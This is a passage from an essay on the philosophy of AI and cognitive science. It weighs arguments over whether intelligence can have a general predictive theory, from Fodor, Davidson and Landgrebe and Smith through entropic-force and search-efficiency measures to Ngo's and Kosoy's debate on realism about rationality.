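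The proof would work if Dr. Ingenia's method had to learn from every possible source of examples. But it would then show only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, though machines have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

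A defender could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones designed to be unlearnable. For example, a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key produces text that nobody can predict without the key. Guerzhoy answers that this only shows that the data lacks the key, which is not an interesting limit on learning. People also do long calculations on paper, and the learning task might be much easier if the data included their working. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner's success depends on how well its built-in assumptions suit its data, so a proof about human behaviour would have to consider which assumptions suit that behaviour.

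Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human minds, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to show that human behaviour is learnable. The low standard set for Dr. Ingenia makes the theorem harder to defend, because AI systems trained on human writing already choose plausible next words far more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues respond that AI systems look human-like only in undemanding tests, and that their errors can't stay small as situations become more complicated. Researchers can test that prediction, but it doesn't follow from a theorem about arbitrary data.

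Even if someone repaired the theorem, it would be an odd basis for the No Model View. Van Rooij and colleagues think that computation is a useful idea for explaining the mind, and they want AI to return to its earlier role as a source of theories. They deny only that engineers can feasibly build a human-like mind by training a machine on examples. The theorem also assumes that the engineer has only examples of behaviour to work from, so it would not rule out a theory that drew on knowledge of how brains or AI systems work inside.

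### Sampling an unpredictable program

Even Turing's program allows some predictions. Suppose an observer tries 10,000 numbers chosen at random and finds that 62 per cent of the replies are even. The share of even replies among all 10^16 possible replies is then very likely to be within about one percentage point of that figure. The observer can predict how many of the next 1,000 random numbers will get even replies without knowing what the reply to any particular number will be.

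Shieber applied the same reasoning to conversations. As long as the sample is random, the reasoning would also work for a mind that exceeded every Turing machine, a program that no checker could classify, and a process without shortcuts.

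## Whether intelligence can be reduced to physics

Sampling allows predictions about cases like those already tested, but predicting new kinds of case requires some account of what produces the behaviour. Physics seems a natural place to look for one, since nearly everyone in this debate accepts that brains and computers obey physical laws. But the fact that a process is physical doesn't necessarily make physics a useful way to predict it. Bank failures are physical processes too, and economists don't predict them from the motion of banknotes.

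To derive a law about one kind of thing from the laws of physics, a scientist needs a link between the two vocabularies. Philosophers call such a link a bridge law. For a simple gas it is

average kinetic energy of a molecule = (3/2) × k × T

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin a molecule has 6.2 × 10^−21 joules on average. With this link, physicists can derive the ideal gas law from the mechanics of molecules. Several philosophers have argued that there can be no such link for minds.

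### Multiple realisation

Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that the same mental state can take many physical forms. An octopus can probably feel pain, though its nervous system is very unlike a mammal's, so pain can't simply be a certain state of a mammal's brain. Jerry Fodor developed the point in "Special Sciences" (1974):

1. A bridge law for a mental kind, M, has to specify the physical kind that goes with it.
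2. Systems with M might consist of neurons, silicon or something nobody has built yet. The physical side of the law would therefore read "P₁ or P₂ or P₃", and so on without end.
3. Physical laws are about kinds such as mass and charge, not about open-ended lists.
4. So laws about M don't reduce to laws of physics.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law in economics, by which bad money drives out good. If worn coins and full-weight coins buy the same amount, people spend the worn ones and keep the others. Money can be coins, banknotes or strings of shell beads, and these have nothing in common that would interest a physicist.

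Fodor thought that economics and psychology have laws of their own, so his argument does not by itself support the No Model View. Jaegwon Kim drew a more sceptical conclusion in 1992. His example was jade, which can be either of two different minerals, jadeite or nephrite. If a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade and all of them are jadeite, the results are no guide to nephrite. If intelligence in brains and intelligence in chips have no more in common than these minerals do, no laws will cover both.

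Temperature shows that a property can take very different physical forms and still obey one set of laws. The light inside a furnace has a temperature although it contains no molecules. Physicists can define temperature the same way for light and for gases, by how much a system's entropy (roughly, the number of ways its parts could be arranged) rises when it gains a little energy. Kim's conclusion therefore follows only if intelligent systems share no comparable quantity, and the variety of materials they are made of doesn't show whether one exists.

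### Davidson's anomalous monism

Donald Davidson's "Mental Events" (1970) denies that exact laws connect minds and matter, while accepting that every mental event is a physical event. The argument runs as follows:

1. Mental events cause physical events. For example, a decision to wave makes an arm move.
2. Whenever one event causes another, some strict law, meaning a law without exceptions, covers the pair.
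3. No strict law links mental descriptions with physical ones.
4. So the law that covers the decision and the movement must be a physical law, and the decision must be a physical event as well as a mental one.

Davidson defended step 3 by describing how people attribute beliefs. Suppose a woman picks up an umbrella as she leaves home. Her neighbour concludes that she thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry. If she then walks through a downpour with the umbrella shut, the neighbour will revise one of these conclusions so that her behaviour makes sense as a whole. People don't revise physical measurements, such as the length of a rod, to make the object seem more reasonable. Davidson inferred that mental and physical descriptions are held to different standards, and that no exact law could connect them.

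Davidson argued only against strict laws, which a theory of intelligence may not need. He accepted that there are rough generalisations about minds, and geologists and biologists also work without exceptionless laws. His argument is also about beliefs and desires, but we can tell whether a chess program won without interpreting its beliefs, and Elo's formula predicts how often it will win.

### Whether physics fixes the computation

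Researchers could describe intelligence as a kind of computation instead of describing neurons or transistors. The triviality argument is an objection to this idea. In 1988 Putnam argued that almost any object carries out every program that takes no input. For example, a rock that passes through four slightly different physical states, s₁ to s₄, runs a program with the steps A, B, A, B if A means "s₁ or s₃" and B means "s₂ or s₄". With different meanings, it would run a different program. If this is right, physics alone doesn't determine what anything computes.

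David Chalmers and others replied that a system runs a program only if it would take the right steps from other starting states and with other inputs. Putnam's labels match only one sequence of states. They are also useless for prediction, because whoever assigns them must already know both the rock's next state and the program's next step.

A milder version of the problem is harder to answer. Suppose an electronic gate gives 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the output is true when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means "true", the output is true when at least one input is true, so the same gate computes OR. The physics of the gate doesn't determine which reading is correct.

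However, an engineer can predict what a robot containing this gate will do without choosing a reading, because the voltages and the motors are the same either way. The problem affects theories that depend on which computation a system is really carrying out, but a theory about its physical results can avoid it.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The philosophical arguments would apply even if scientists had a perfect physical description of the brain. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, revised 2025), Landgrebe and Smith argue that no such description is available. They hold that the mind is physical, but mathematics can't model it well enough for a machine to reproduce it.

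They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, list these properties of complex systems, explained here in simpler terms:

- evolutionary character: new kinds of part and behaviour appear over time;
- dependent interactions: the effect of one part on another depends on what both are doing;
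- force overlay: several physical forces act at once;
- non-equilibrium dynamics: energy keeps flowing through the system;
- context dependence: the same part behaves differently in different surroundings;
- no stable phase space: no fixed set of possible states covers everything the system may do;
- non-ergodicity: the average over one long history can differ from the average over many histories.

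Non-ergodicity is central to their formal argument. They illustrate it with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, of the original stake. After 20 rounds, players who started with $100 will have about $265 on average, while a player with ten wins and ten losses will have about $35.

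Machine learning has a similar weakness. Its guarantees, like the one for Shieber's random samples, cover only new cases from the same source as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that such changes remove the guarantee, but a system without a guarantee may still succeed. The gamble is also a poor example of something mathematics can't handle, since anyone can calculate both the group's average and the typical player's result. They answer that real complex systems lack the regularity of this simple case. The obstacle would then be irregularity, and they would have to show that human behaviour is too irregular for mathematics to handle.

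Proponents of the No Model View also discuss the argument that a computer could simulate a brain because brains are physical. The simulation would require the brain's equations, the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, and a description of everything the brain exchanges energy and information with. Nobody can measure all that, and even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible history. This is a strong objection to predicting people atom by atom, but most AI developers don't attempt that.

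### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes the claim that no mathematics known today can fully model a complex system from the claim that no mathematics ever could. The halting problem is impossible to solve in the stronger sense, because a program that solved it would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction from a model of the brain. They say that such a model would require discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus, and cite physicists who thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport answers that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus either.

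Landgrebe and Smith's own wording supports this reply. They present their conclusion as an impossibility, but in their 2026 paper they write that simulation in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models", meaning that the models can't be obtained in practice.

Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith set the standard too high. An emulation copies how a system works, while a simulation only has to produce the same results. A machine with human-level intelligence would need to perform within the human range, and humans make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which no human driver is. Rapaport adds that every model leaves things out, and that an agent that tried to account for everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

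Landgrebe and Smith had already argued in the book that even approximate models of complex systems must fail, because their errors grow exponentially. Errors in weather forecasts also grow this way, so nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year, but tomorrow's forecast is still useful. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) themselves compare a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, but the comparison supports Rapaport's position more than theirs.

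Their argument would also give the No Model View an odd scope. They class machines as logic systems, so by their own account equations can capture how an AI system works. The argument therefore rules out, at most, a theory of human minds and any theory that covers both minds and machines.

### Conversation since 2022

Some of the book's claims are specific enough to check. In a passage Rapaport quotes, it claims that it is "impossible to even begin to collect the gigantic amounts of data" needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. It also predicts that machines will miss puns and answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question.

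OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after the first edition. By 2024, Rapaport thought it arguably gave appropriate responses in any conversation, though without understanding them. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute Turing tests in 2025 is further evidence that AI systems can respond appropriately. Today's systems explain puns and respond to emergencies with urgent advice, though they still make mistakes. The claim that nobody could collect enough data was wrong, at least for ordinary conversation.

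Landgrebe and Smith now answer that high test scores often reflect flawed tests, or training data that contain the answers. For example, OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't prove their thesis, but they predict that machines tested on fresh material will fail on sequences of words and symbols absent from their training data.

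Taken literally, this prediction has already failed, because almost any long question is a sequence nobody has written before. AI systems have also produced results that their training data could not have contained. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write programs and tests them automatically, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. A defender could say that AlphaEvolve only recombined familiar ideas, but mathematicians often do that too, and the prediction would then need a testable definition of novelty.

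### Lee on the length of explanations

The computer scientist Edward Lee notes that large language models consist of simple arithmetic repeated a vast number of times. Engineers know every step but still can't say why a system gives one answer and not another. Lee compares explaining an answer through these steps to explaining Russia's invasion of Ukraine by the laws of physics. A person refused a bank loan would learn nothing from a list of a trillion calculations that ended in a number below one. People can follow only short chains of reasoning, and Lee suggests that intelligent behaviour may have no explanation like the one Newton's laws give for motion.

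Lee also argues that certainty prevents learning. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis A after an observation B:

P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) / P(B)

If a self-driving car's software assigns zero probability to a pedestrian being under the car, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the sensors detect. This is a good reason not to build machines that are certain of their models, but it doesn't limit what an observer can know about them. Someone who knows the software's starting probabilities can use the rule to predict exactly how the software will update them.

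Lee's point about length applies to explanations that list every step, but a process with a huge number of steps may also have a short description. For example, the Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, but we can use Newton's laws to predict its orbit without modelling each atom.

### Laws that ignore the parts

A coarse-grained law relates large-scale quantities to each other without tracking the individual parts of the system. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who points out that a balloonist doesn't need the mechanics of individual atoms. Suppose a balloon holds 2,800 cubic metres of air at 100 °C, and the air outside is at 15 °C. The outside air weighs about 1.23 kilograms per cubic metre and the inside air about 0.95. We can calculate from these figures, without tracking the movements of some 5 × 10^28 molecules, that the balloon can lift roughly 780 kilograms,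 including its own fabric and basket.

Such laws also cover one of Landgrebe and Smith's examples. They say that the particles in a still bottle of water behave ergodically, but stop doing so when someone heats the bottle. Yet it is easy to calculate how long a 2,000-watt kettle takes to heat a litre of water from 20 °C to 100 °C. The water needs about 335,000 joules, which takes about 168 seconds, plus a little longer to make up for escaping heat.

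Psychology has a few coarse-grained laws as well. In 1954 Paul Fitts found that the time a person takes to point at a target is close to

a + b × log₂(2D / W)

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the equipment. If the target is 16 centimetres away and 2 centimetres wide, the logarithm is 4. Halving the width raises it to 5, so the movement takes b longer, perhaps a tenth of a second. The law works for hands, feet and computer mice, despite their different mechanisms. It has exceptions, as Davidson would expect, and it describes people, whom Landgrebe and Smith consider complex systems. None of the arguments from physics, then, rules out every coarse-grained law of the mind.

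Pointing is a small part of what people do, and intelligence in general may be harder to describe with a coarse-grained law, because some small details can greatly change how an intelligent system behaves. Moving one molecule makes no measurable difference to a balloon, but adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse what a person or an AI system does. Averages over many tasks, such as the share of problems a system solves, are much steadier than single answers, so a coarse-grained law of intelligence would probably have to describe averages.

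In *A Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2024) proposes a theory of this type, meant to cover physical systems, living things and AI. Hochberg argues that the theory has to use large-scale quantities because there is no single objective way to represent reasoning or imagination in detail. It divides intelligence into solving, which reduces uncertainty about the immediate problem, and planning, which breaks a complex goal into smaller ones. Hochberg admits that the framework is not yet readily testable. Two other proposals have produced numerical results.

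### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, suggest that intelligent behaviour comes from keeping as many futures open as possible. They define the causal path entropy of a state as

S = −k × Σ P(path) × ln P(path)

The sum runs over every path the system might take from its present state within a chosen time, the horizon. S is large when many different paths are about equally likely. They then imagine a force that pushes the system towards states with higher S:

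F = T_c × (the rate at which S increases with position)

where T_c sets how strong the push is.

For example, a particle in a corridor with five positions moves one place left or right at random each second, but from an end position it can only move back. With a horizon of two seconds, a particle in the middle has four equally likely paths, or 2 bits of entropy. A particle at an end has only two, or 1 bit, so the force pushes it towards the middle.

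Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems with such a force:

- A particle in a box moved to the centre.
- A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole upright and kept it balanced.
- A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc trapped inside.
- Two discs in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach.

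They compare the last two to tests of tool use and cooperation in animals. Interesting behaviour appeared when the force was strong enough (to lift the pole, for example) and the horizon was longer than the time the pole takes to swing.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that the force should be zero in the simpler cases. In these simulations the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, and Kappen proved that S is then the same everywhere, at least when time advances in steps. The walls don't help, because particles bounce off them without losing any paths. The corridor shows why:

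| Position of the particle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in bits, if a particle at the end can only move back | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Entropy in bits, if a particle that hits the wall stays where it is | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the bottom row, the particle always has two possible outcomes each second, so no position is better than another and there is no force. Kappen acknowledges that the tool and cooperation results might have another explanation if the calculation left some moving parts unobserved, but finds no other explanation for the particle and pole results.

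Even without this problem, the simulations would not show that the force exists in nature, because the programmers added it to the equations. No such force drives an ordinary gas molecule to the centre of a box. The idea is more plausible as a rule of thumb for predicting what animals choose. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets it as an assumption of maximum ignorance, under which every available future is equally likely. If one door leads to three rooms and another to one, this gives the testable prediction that three quarters of a group will take the first door.

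As a general account of intelligence, the rule leaves out goals that require giving up options. A chess player who sees checkmate in one move plays it, even though it ends the game and leaves no further moves to choose from.

### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, measure intelligence by how much searching it saves. They first describe a problem by its possible states, the moves between them, the moves that are forbidden, a way of judging states, and how far ahead the system looks. Search efficiency is then

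K = log₁₀(cost of a blind search / cost of the organism's search)

The blind search makes random moves in the same problem. K is 0 if the organism does no better than chance, and each increase of 1 in K means the search is ten times as efficient.

One example is an amoeba that moves 100 micrometres towards a chemical signal. Its random movements spread at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, so wandering that distance would take about 100² / 35, or 286 minutes (roughly 17,000 seconds). Real amoebas following the signal take about 100 seconds. K is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two times, or about 2.2.

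The other example is a flatworm. Barium chloride in the water makes the heads of these worms disintegrate within days, but by day 37 the worms have grown new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 genes are more or less active in the new heads than in ordinary ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the cost of a blind search in four steps:

1. Suppose that tolerance requires changing one particular set of ten genes out of the 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10^27 such sets.
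2. Suppose that 100,000 cells each try a new set every 30 hours. Trying them all takes 5.6 × 10^22 rounds.
3. That is about 6 × 10^27 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe.
4. The worm takes 37 days, or 3.2 × 10^6 seconds. Dividing one by the other gives about 2 × 10^21, so K is about 21.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, but it depends heavily on the assumption that ten genes must change. If five genes were enough, there would be about 1.2 × 10^15 sets to try, and K would fall to between 8 and 9. With two genes, a blind search would take about 45 days and K would be only 0.1. The estimate also assumes that changing only some of the right genes gives the cells no hint. They acknowledge that K is only as good as its random baseline. They also say that the observer defines the problem, which brings back some of the freedom that Putnam exploited with the rock.

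K is meant to place amoebas, flatworms and vertebrate brains on the same scale, but it can give strange rankings. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements. Random turns at one a second would take around 4 × 10^19 seconds to solve it, so someone who solves it in a minute has a K of about 18. That is less than the flatworm's 21, but nobody would conclude that the flatworm is more intelligent.

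K changes even for one organism doing one kind of task. If the amoeba's food is twice as far away, random wandering takes four times as long to reach it, while moving steadily towards it takes only twice as long. K therefore rises by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, though the amoeba is no more capable. This is a quantitative prediction, but it comes from the laws of diffusion and the amoeba's steady speed, not from its earlier K.

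*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) proposes another measure, which is how efficiently a system turns irreversible information processing, such as erasing a memory, into physical effects that serve a goal. Energy and erased information have the same units in every system, which should make the baseline less arbitrary than a random search, but someone still has to decide what the goal is.

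Chis-Ciure and Levin took both their examples from published experiments, so they have so far used K only to describe known results. They could test K as a law by measuring it for several organisms on one set of problems and checking whether it predicts which organism will do best on another set.

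## A few principles or many special cases

A measure such as search efficiency could become a law only if amoebas, flatworms and people had enough in common for one law to cover them. Another argument for the No Model View is that they have too little in common, because intelligence, though real and physical, consists of a great many special-case solutions. An accurate theory of it would then be about as long as a list of those solutions.

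*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) defines the intelligibility of intelligence as the degree to which efficient general intelligence follows from simple principles, as results in physics do, rather than from many special-case solutions. Its example of an optimist about intelligibility is John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". He said that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the engineering project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, on the other side, compared the mind to a Swiss army knife. In their view, evolution added separate mental tools for separate problems, such as detecting cheats.

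### Brains, octopuses and phone books

Salamon and colleagues looked for evidence in how brains evolved. If intelligence follows from simple principles, evolution should be able to increase it by copying existing brain structures, much as engineers speed up a parallel computer by adding more circuits of the same design. If intelligence is instead a collection of unrelated tricks, every increase requires new tricks that simple changes to the old ones won't produce.

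Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which they count as evidence for simple principles. But the correlation among humans is weak. It was about 0.33 in the study they cite and 0.24 in a larger one in 2015, so brain size accounts for only about 6 to 11 per cent of the variation in test scores. Size alone is also a poor guide across species, because where the extra neurons are seems to matter a great deal. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons and a human about 86 billion, but nearly all of the elephant's are in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement.

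Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses resembled a flatworm, so complex learning seems fairly easy to evolve once such an animal exists. Evolving that animal may have been much harder. If nervous systems arise on only one planet in a billion, any creatures who wonder how likely that is will live on one of those planets, and nervous systems will seem more likely to them than they are. Convergent evolution also doesn't show whether octopuses and crows learn by the same principles or by two different sets of tricks.

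Other evidence is mixed. People are very good at evolutionarily old tasks, such as seeing and finding their way, and bad at new ones, such as long mental arithmetic. They often handle new tasks by using old abilities, for example by picturing an abstract problem. Salamon and colleagues infer that specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones, but that many specific abilities together can approximate general intelligence. Human culture has gained from both general inventions, such as the scientific method, and special ones, such as potato farming. As examples from AI, Salamon and colleagues give a general tool for reasoning about probabilities and a special one, PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

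They also point out that a learning method that can match any computable predictor fits in 100 lines of Python. But like AIXI, it needs unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that an *efficient* method can be simple. Their most interesting theoretical argument uses the no-free-lunch theorems to infer that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share some regularity that it exploits, so a theory of intelligence would be partly a theory of the world.

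Salamon and colleagues conclude that the evidence "weakly" favours intelligibility and call it extremely preliminary, which seems a fair judgement for 2010. Later AI systems provided a much better test of the argument from extra copies. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had almost the same design as GPT-2, but with more and larger copies of the same layers and over a hundred times as many weights. It could do many things that GPT-2 could not.

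### Dreyfus and Fodor

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that human skill doesn't consist in following rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe how a beginner learning to drive follows a rule, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour. With practice the driver begins to respond to the sound of the engine, and eventually changes gear without thinking. The brothers also asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, though the sums left him almost no attention for working out moves.

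Dreyfus also argued that every practical rule has exceptions, and that a second rule for when to apply the first will have exceptions too. At some point, a person must see what the situation calls for without relying on another rule.

This was a strong case against the "expert systems" of the 1980s, whose builders interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules, but it is a weaker case against theories in general. Cyclists can't state the equations that keep a bicycle upright, but physicists can, so there may be a theory of a skill even when the people who have it can't put it into rules. By 1988 the Dreyfus brothers accepted that neural networks might behave intelligently without containing any theory of the world. If so, engineers could succeed where theorists had failed, as a supporter of the No Model View would expect.

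Jerry Fodor thought that psychology has its own laws, but he was pessimistic about its most important subject. *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) divides the mind into specialised modules and central processes. A module uses only its own information. In a well-known illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. Fodor thought that scientists could study modules successfully because so little affects each one.

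Central processes, such as deciding what to believe, have no such boundary. Any fact might bear on any other. Fodor's example was that botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if someone thought of a way to connect them. A person with 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three to consider. Nobody knew how people find the few that matter. Fodor proposed, half in jest, a law that the more a mental process draws on everything a person knows, the less anybody understands it.

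AI systems now do a good part of what puzzled Fodor. In the usual design, a language model scores how relevant each word in a text is to each later word. A text of 1,000 words requires about half a million comparisons at each stage. The formula for the score is short, but its weights are set by training and determine which words count as relevant. Engineers have therefore built systems that find distant connections, though they still lack the science that Fodor thought was out of reach.

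### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error in machines, drew a general lesson from this kind of success in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in what people know about the task. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. Sutton singles out two of these, search and learning. He concludes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and build only the methods that can discover this complexity.

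The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the successes in vision also depended on human insight. Convolutional networks, which made the breakthrough in recognising photographs, have a built-in principle that a cat on the left of a picture looks much like a cat on the right. Later results favour Sutton on this point. Simon and colleagues report that transformers, which lack that principle, do about as well as convolutional networks when researchers match the data, computing power and training methods.

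Sutton's position is unusual because it combines parts of both views. Like Cosmides and Tooby, he thinks the contents of a mind are many special cases, but he also thinks the method that produces them can be simple, as McCarthy hoped.

### Momentum and fitness

Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in 2018 to question whether intelligence is the kind of thing that has equations. Momentum has one, mass times velocity. If a 1,000-kilogram car moving at 20 metres per second hits an identical stationary car and they lock together, both will move off at 10 metres per second, whatever they are made of. Evolutionary fitness has no comparable equation. A white coat helps a hare on snow but endangers it on bare ground, and the effects of thousands of other traits vary in the same way. Ngo argued that biologists lack an equation because an organism's fitness depends on more or less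 everything about it and its surroundings, not because they know too little.

Ngo suspected that intelligence, like evolutionary fitness, has no simple formula, mainly because human minds and neural networks are both so messy. One objection is that human intelligence must rest on general principles, since people can solve problems, such as algebra, that evolution never prepared them for. Ngo replied that an animal can also be fit in a place its ancestors never saw. Rabbits did extremely well in Australia, but that doesn't mean fitness has a simple formula.

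Abram Demski, who worked on the mathematical theory of agents, accepted that rationality is probably more like fitness than momentum, but thought this mattered little. Biologists can't calculate fitness from an organism's traits, yet the theory of evolution is one of the great successes of science. He argued that researchers should want a comparable theory of rational agents if one were available.

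Biology bears this out with numbers. Suppose bacteria with a certain mutation leave 5 per cent more descendants per generation than the others. The ratio of mutants to others then grows by a factor of 1.05 each time, so a mutation in 1 per cent of the population will reach half of it after about 94 generations. Here someone has to measure the fitness advantage first. In other cases the theory makes predictions without such a measurement. In 1967 William Hamilton considered wasps whose offspring mate only with others that hatch in the same place. If n mothers lay their eggs there, the best share of sons for each mother is, in the simplest version,

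(n − 1) / 2n

A lone mother should produce just enough sons to fertilise her daughters, because extra sons would only compete with each other. With two mothers, sons should make up a quarter of the offspring, and with ten, 45 per cent. Biologists later found that some parasitic wasps adjust their broods roughly this way.

Such laws are general, predictive and quantitative, even though nobody has a formula for the fitness of a wasp. The comparison with fitness therefore supports the No Model View less than it first seems to. It suggests that no formula will calculate a system's intelligence from its parts, but other laws about intelligent systems could still exist.

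Ngo answered that AI safety researchers are like people who want to build better birds. The theory of evolution implies that species adapt faster when they reproduce sexually, but this doesn't help the bird builders design a wing. An abstract theory of intelligence might likewise imply that agents do better with more computing power, which the researchers already know.

### Kosoy's coastline

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, defended the realist side with an argument from Occam's razor. People expect a simple theory of fundamental physics but not a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all the continents on all planets. A theory of planets can still predict which continent shapes are possible and which are likely. Kosoy argued that a human brain is likewise one arbitrary mind, full of evolutionary accidents, so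 its messiness isn't evidence against a simple theory of minds in general.

Kosoy added that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, because people use it to find the laws of physics. Ngo doubted that this makes rationality simple, because people use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, yet mathematics is far more complicated than the game.

Another commenter argued that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The school method for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps. Strassen's method takes about n^2.8 and is harder to explain. Methods that bring the exponent below 2.4 are far more complicated. If general intelligence is like this, the best methods for it might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Kosoy replied that a theory could describe how performance depends on a method's length and running time, whether a simple method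 comes close to the best possible exponent or the methods get longer without limit as they improve.

The distinction between one mind and all minds is a good reply to the argument from messiness, but it also means a realist can promise less. The theory of continents doesn't predict the coastline of Africa, and a general theory of minds might likewise predict little about what next year's AI system will be able to do, which is close to the no-use claim.

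Kosoy thought theory would be useful even so, and gave the example of cryptography. People used secret codes for thousands of years with little theory, and in the 1960s the subject would still have looked like a messy collection of tricks. Cryptographers can now show that many different systems are secure as long as a small number of mathematical conjectures are true. If one of those conjectures turns out to be false, cryptographers will know which guarantees no longer hold.

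### Ngo's revisions

Ngo later distinguished how intelligence functions from what it is, two questions that the original comparison had treated as one. Ngo's example was electricity. Georg Ohm published the law relating voltage, current and resistance in 1827, and anyone could use it to calculate that 12 volts across 4 ohms drives a current of 3 amperes. Physicists did not identify the electron until 1897. People can therefore have accurate laws of how something functions long before they know what it is, though knowing what it is eventually helps with puzzling cases.

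This revised account distinguishes the intelligibility of intelligence, which is about how lawlike its functioning is, from realism about rationality, which is about whether intelligence remains well defined at its limit, as "perfect rationality". Ngo doubted that it does, by analogy with biological fitness, which makes sense even though "perfect fitness" does not. Imagining an organism with infinitely many offspring doesn't help biologists understand rabbits. Demski partly agreed, but pointed out that some of the research in question was already about reasoners with limited computing power. Researchers had inherited the ideal of perfect rationality from decision theory and were trying to make it more realistic.

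By 2025 Ngo had largely changed sides. The change came up in a discussion of *Agent foundations* (Alex_Altair, 2025), which argues that the theory of agents resembles the theory of computation. Turing worked out, mostly by thinking, what computers could do before anyone had built a modern one, and someone might do the same for agents.

An anonymous commenter objected that computation may be an exception in having an exact and elegant theory, because many other things that people understand intuitively do not have one. The commenter quoted an earlier exchange in which someone had compared realists to astronomers who wrongly believed that planets move in circles but were right to look for a simple rule. Ngo had replied that sociologists who study happiness, or investors who want to know why start-ups succeed, would learn more from experience than from increasingly elegant equations.

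About a month later, Ngo wrote in the thread that this position had changed "dramatically". Ngo now endorsed something very close to realism about rationality, and thought that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. Ngo gave no argument for the new view in that comment, so it is only weak evidence that the earlier arguments were wrong. The objection about computation still stands. Alex_Altair said that the aim was a theory with testable predictions about present systems, but that after more than three years no theory was ready to test.

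### A simple recipe with an intricate result

Salamon and colleagues thought that the intelligibility of intelligence would shape how AI developed. Deep learning matches neither of the patterns they described.

| | Expected if intelligence is intelligible | Expected if it isn't | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | Conceptual breakthroughs | More hardware, or many special techniques | A few general methods and vastly more hardware |
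| Use of neuroscience | Researchers see why the brain works | Researchers copy the brain's tricks | A little inspiration, mostly early on |
| Designers' understanding | Clear enough to prove a system safe | Black boxes | Black boxes |

The mismatch arises because intelligibility covers two things. One is the method that produces an intelligent system, and the other is the system it produces. In deep learning the method is short. At its core is a rule called gradient descent, which adjusts every weight in the network over and over:

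new weight = old weight − η × slope

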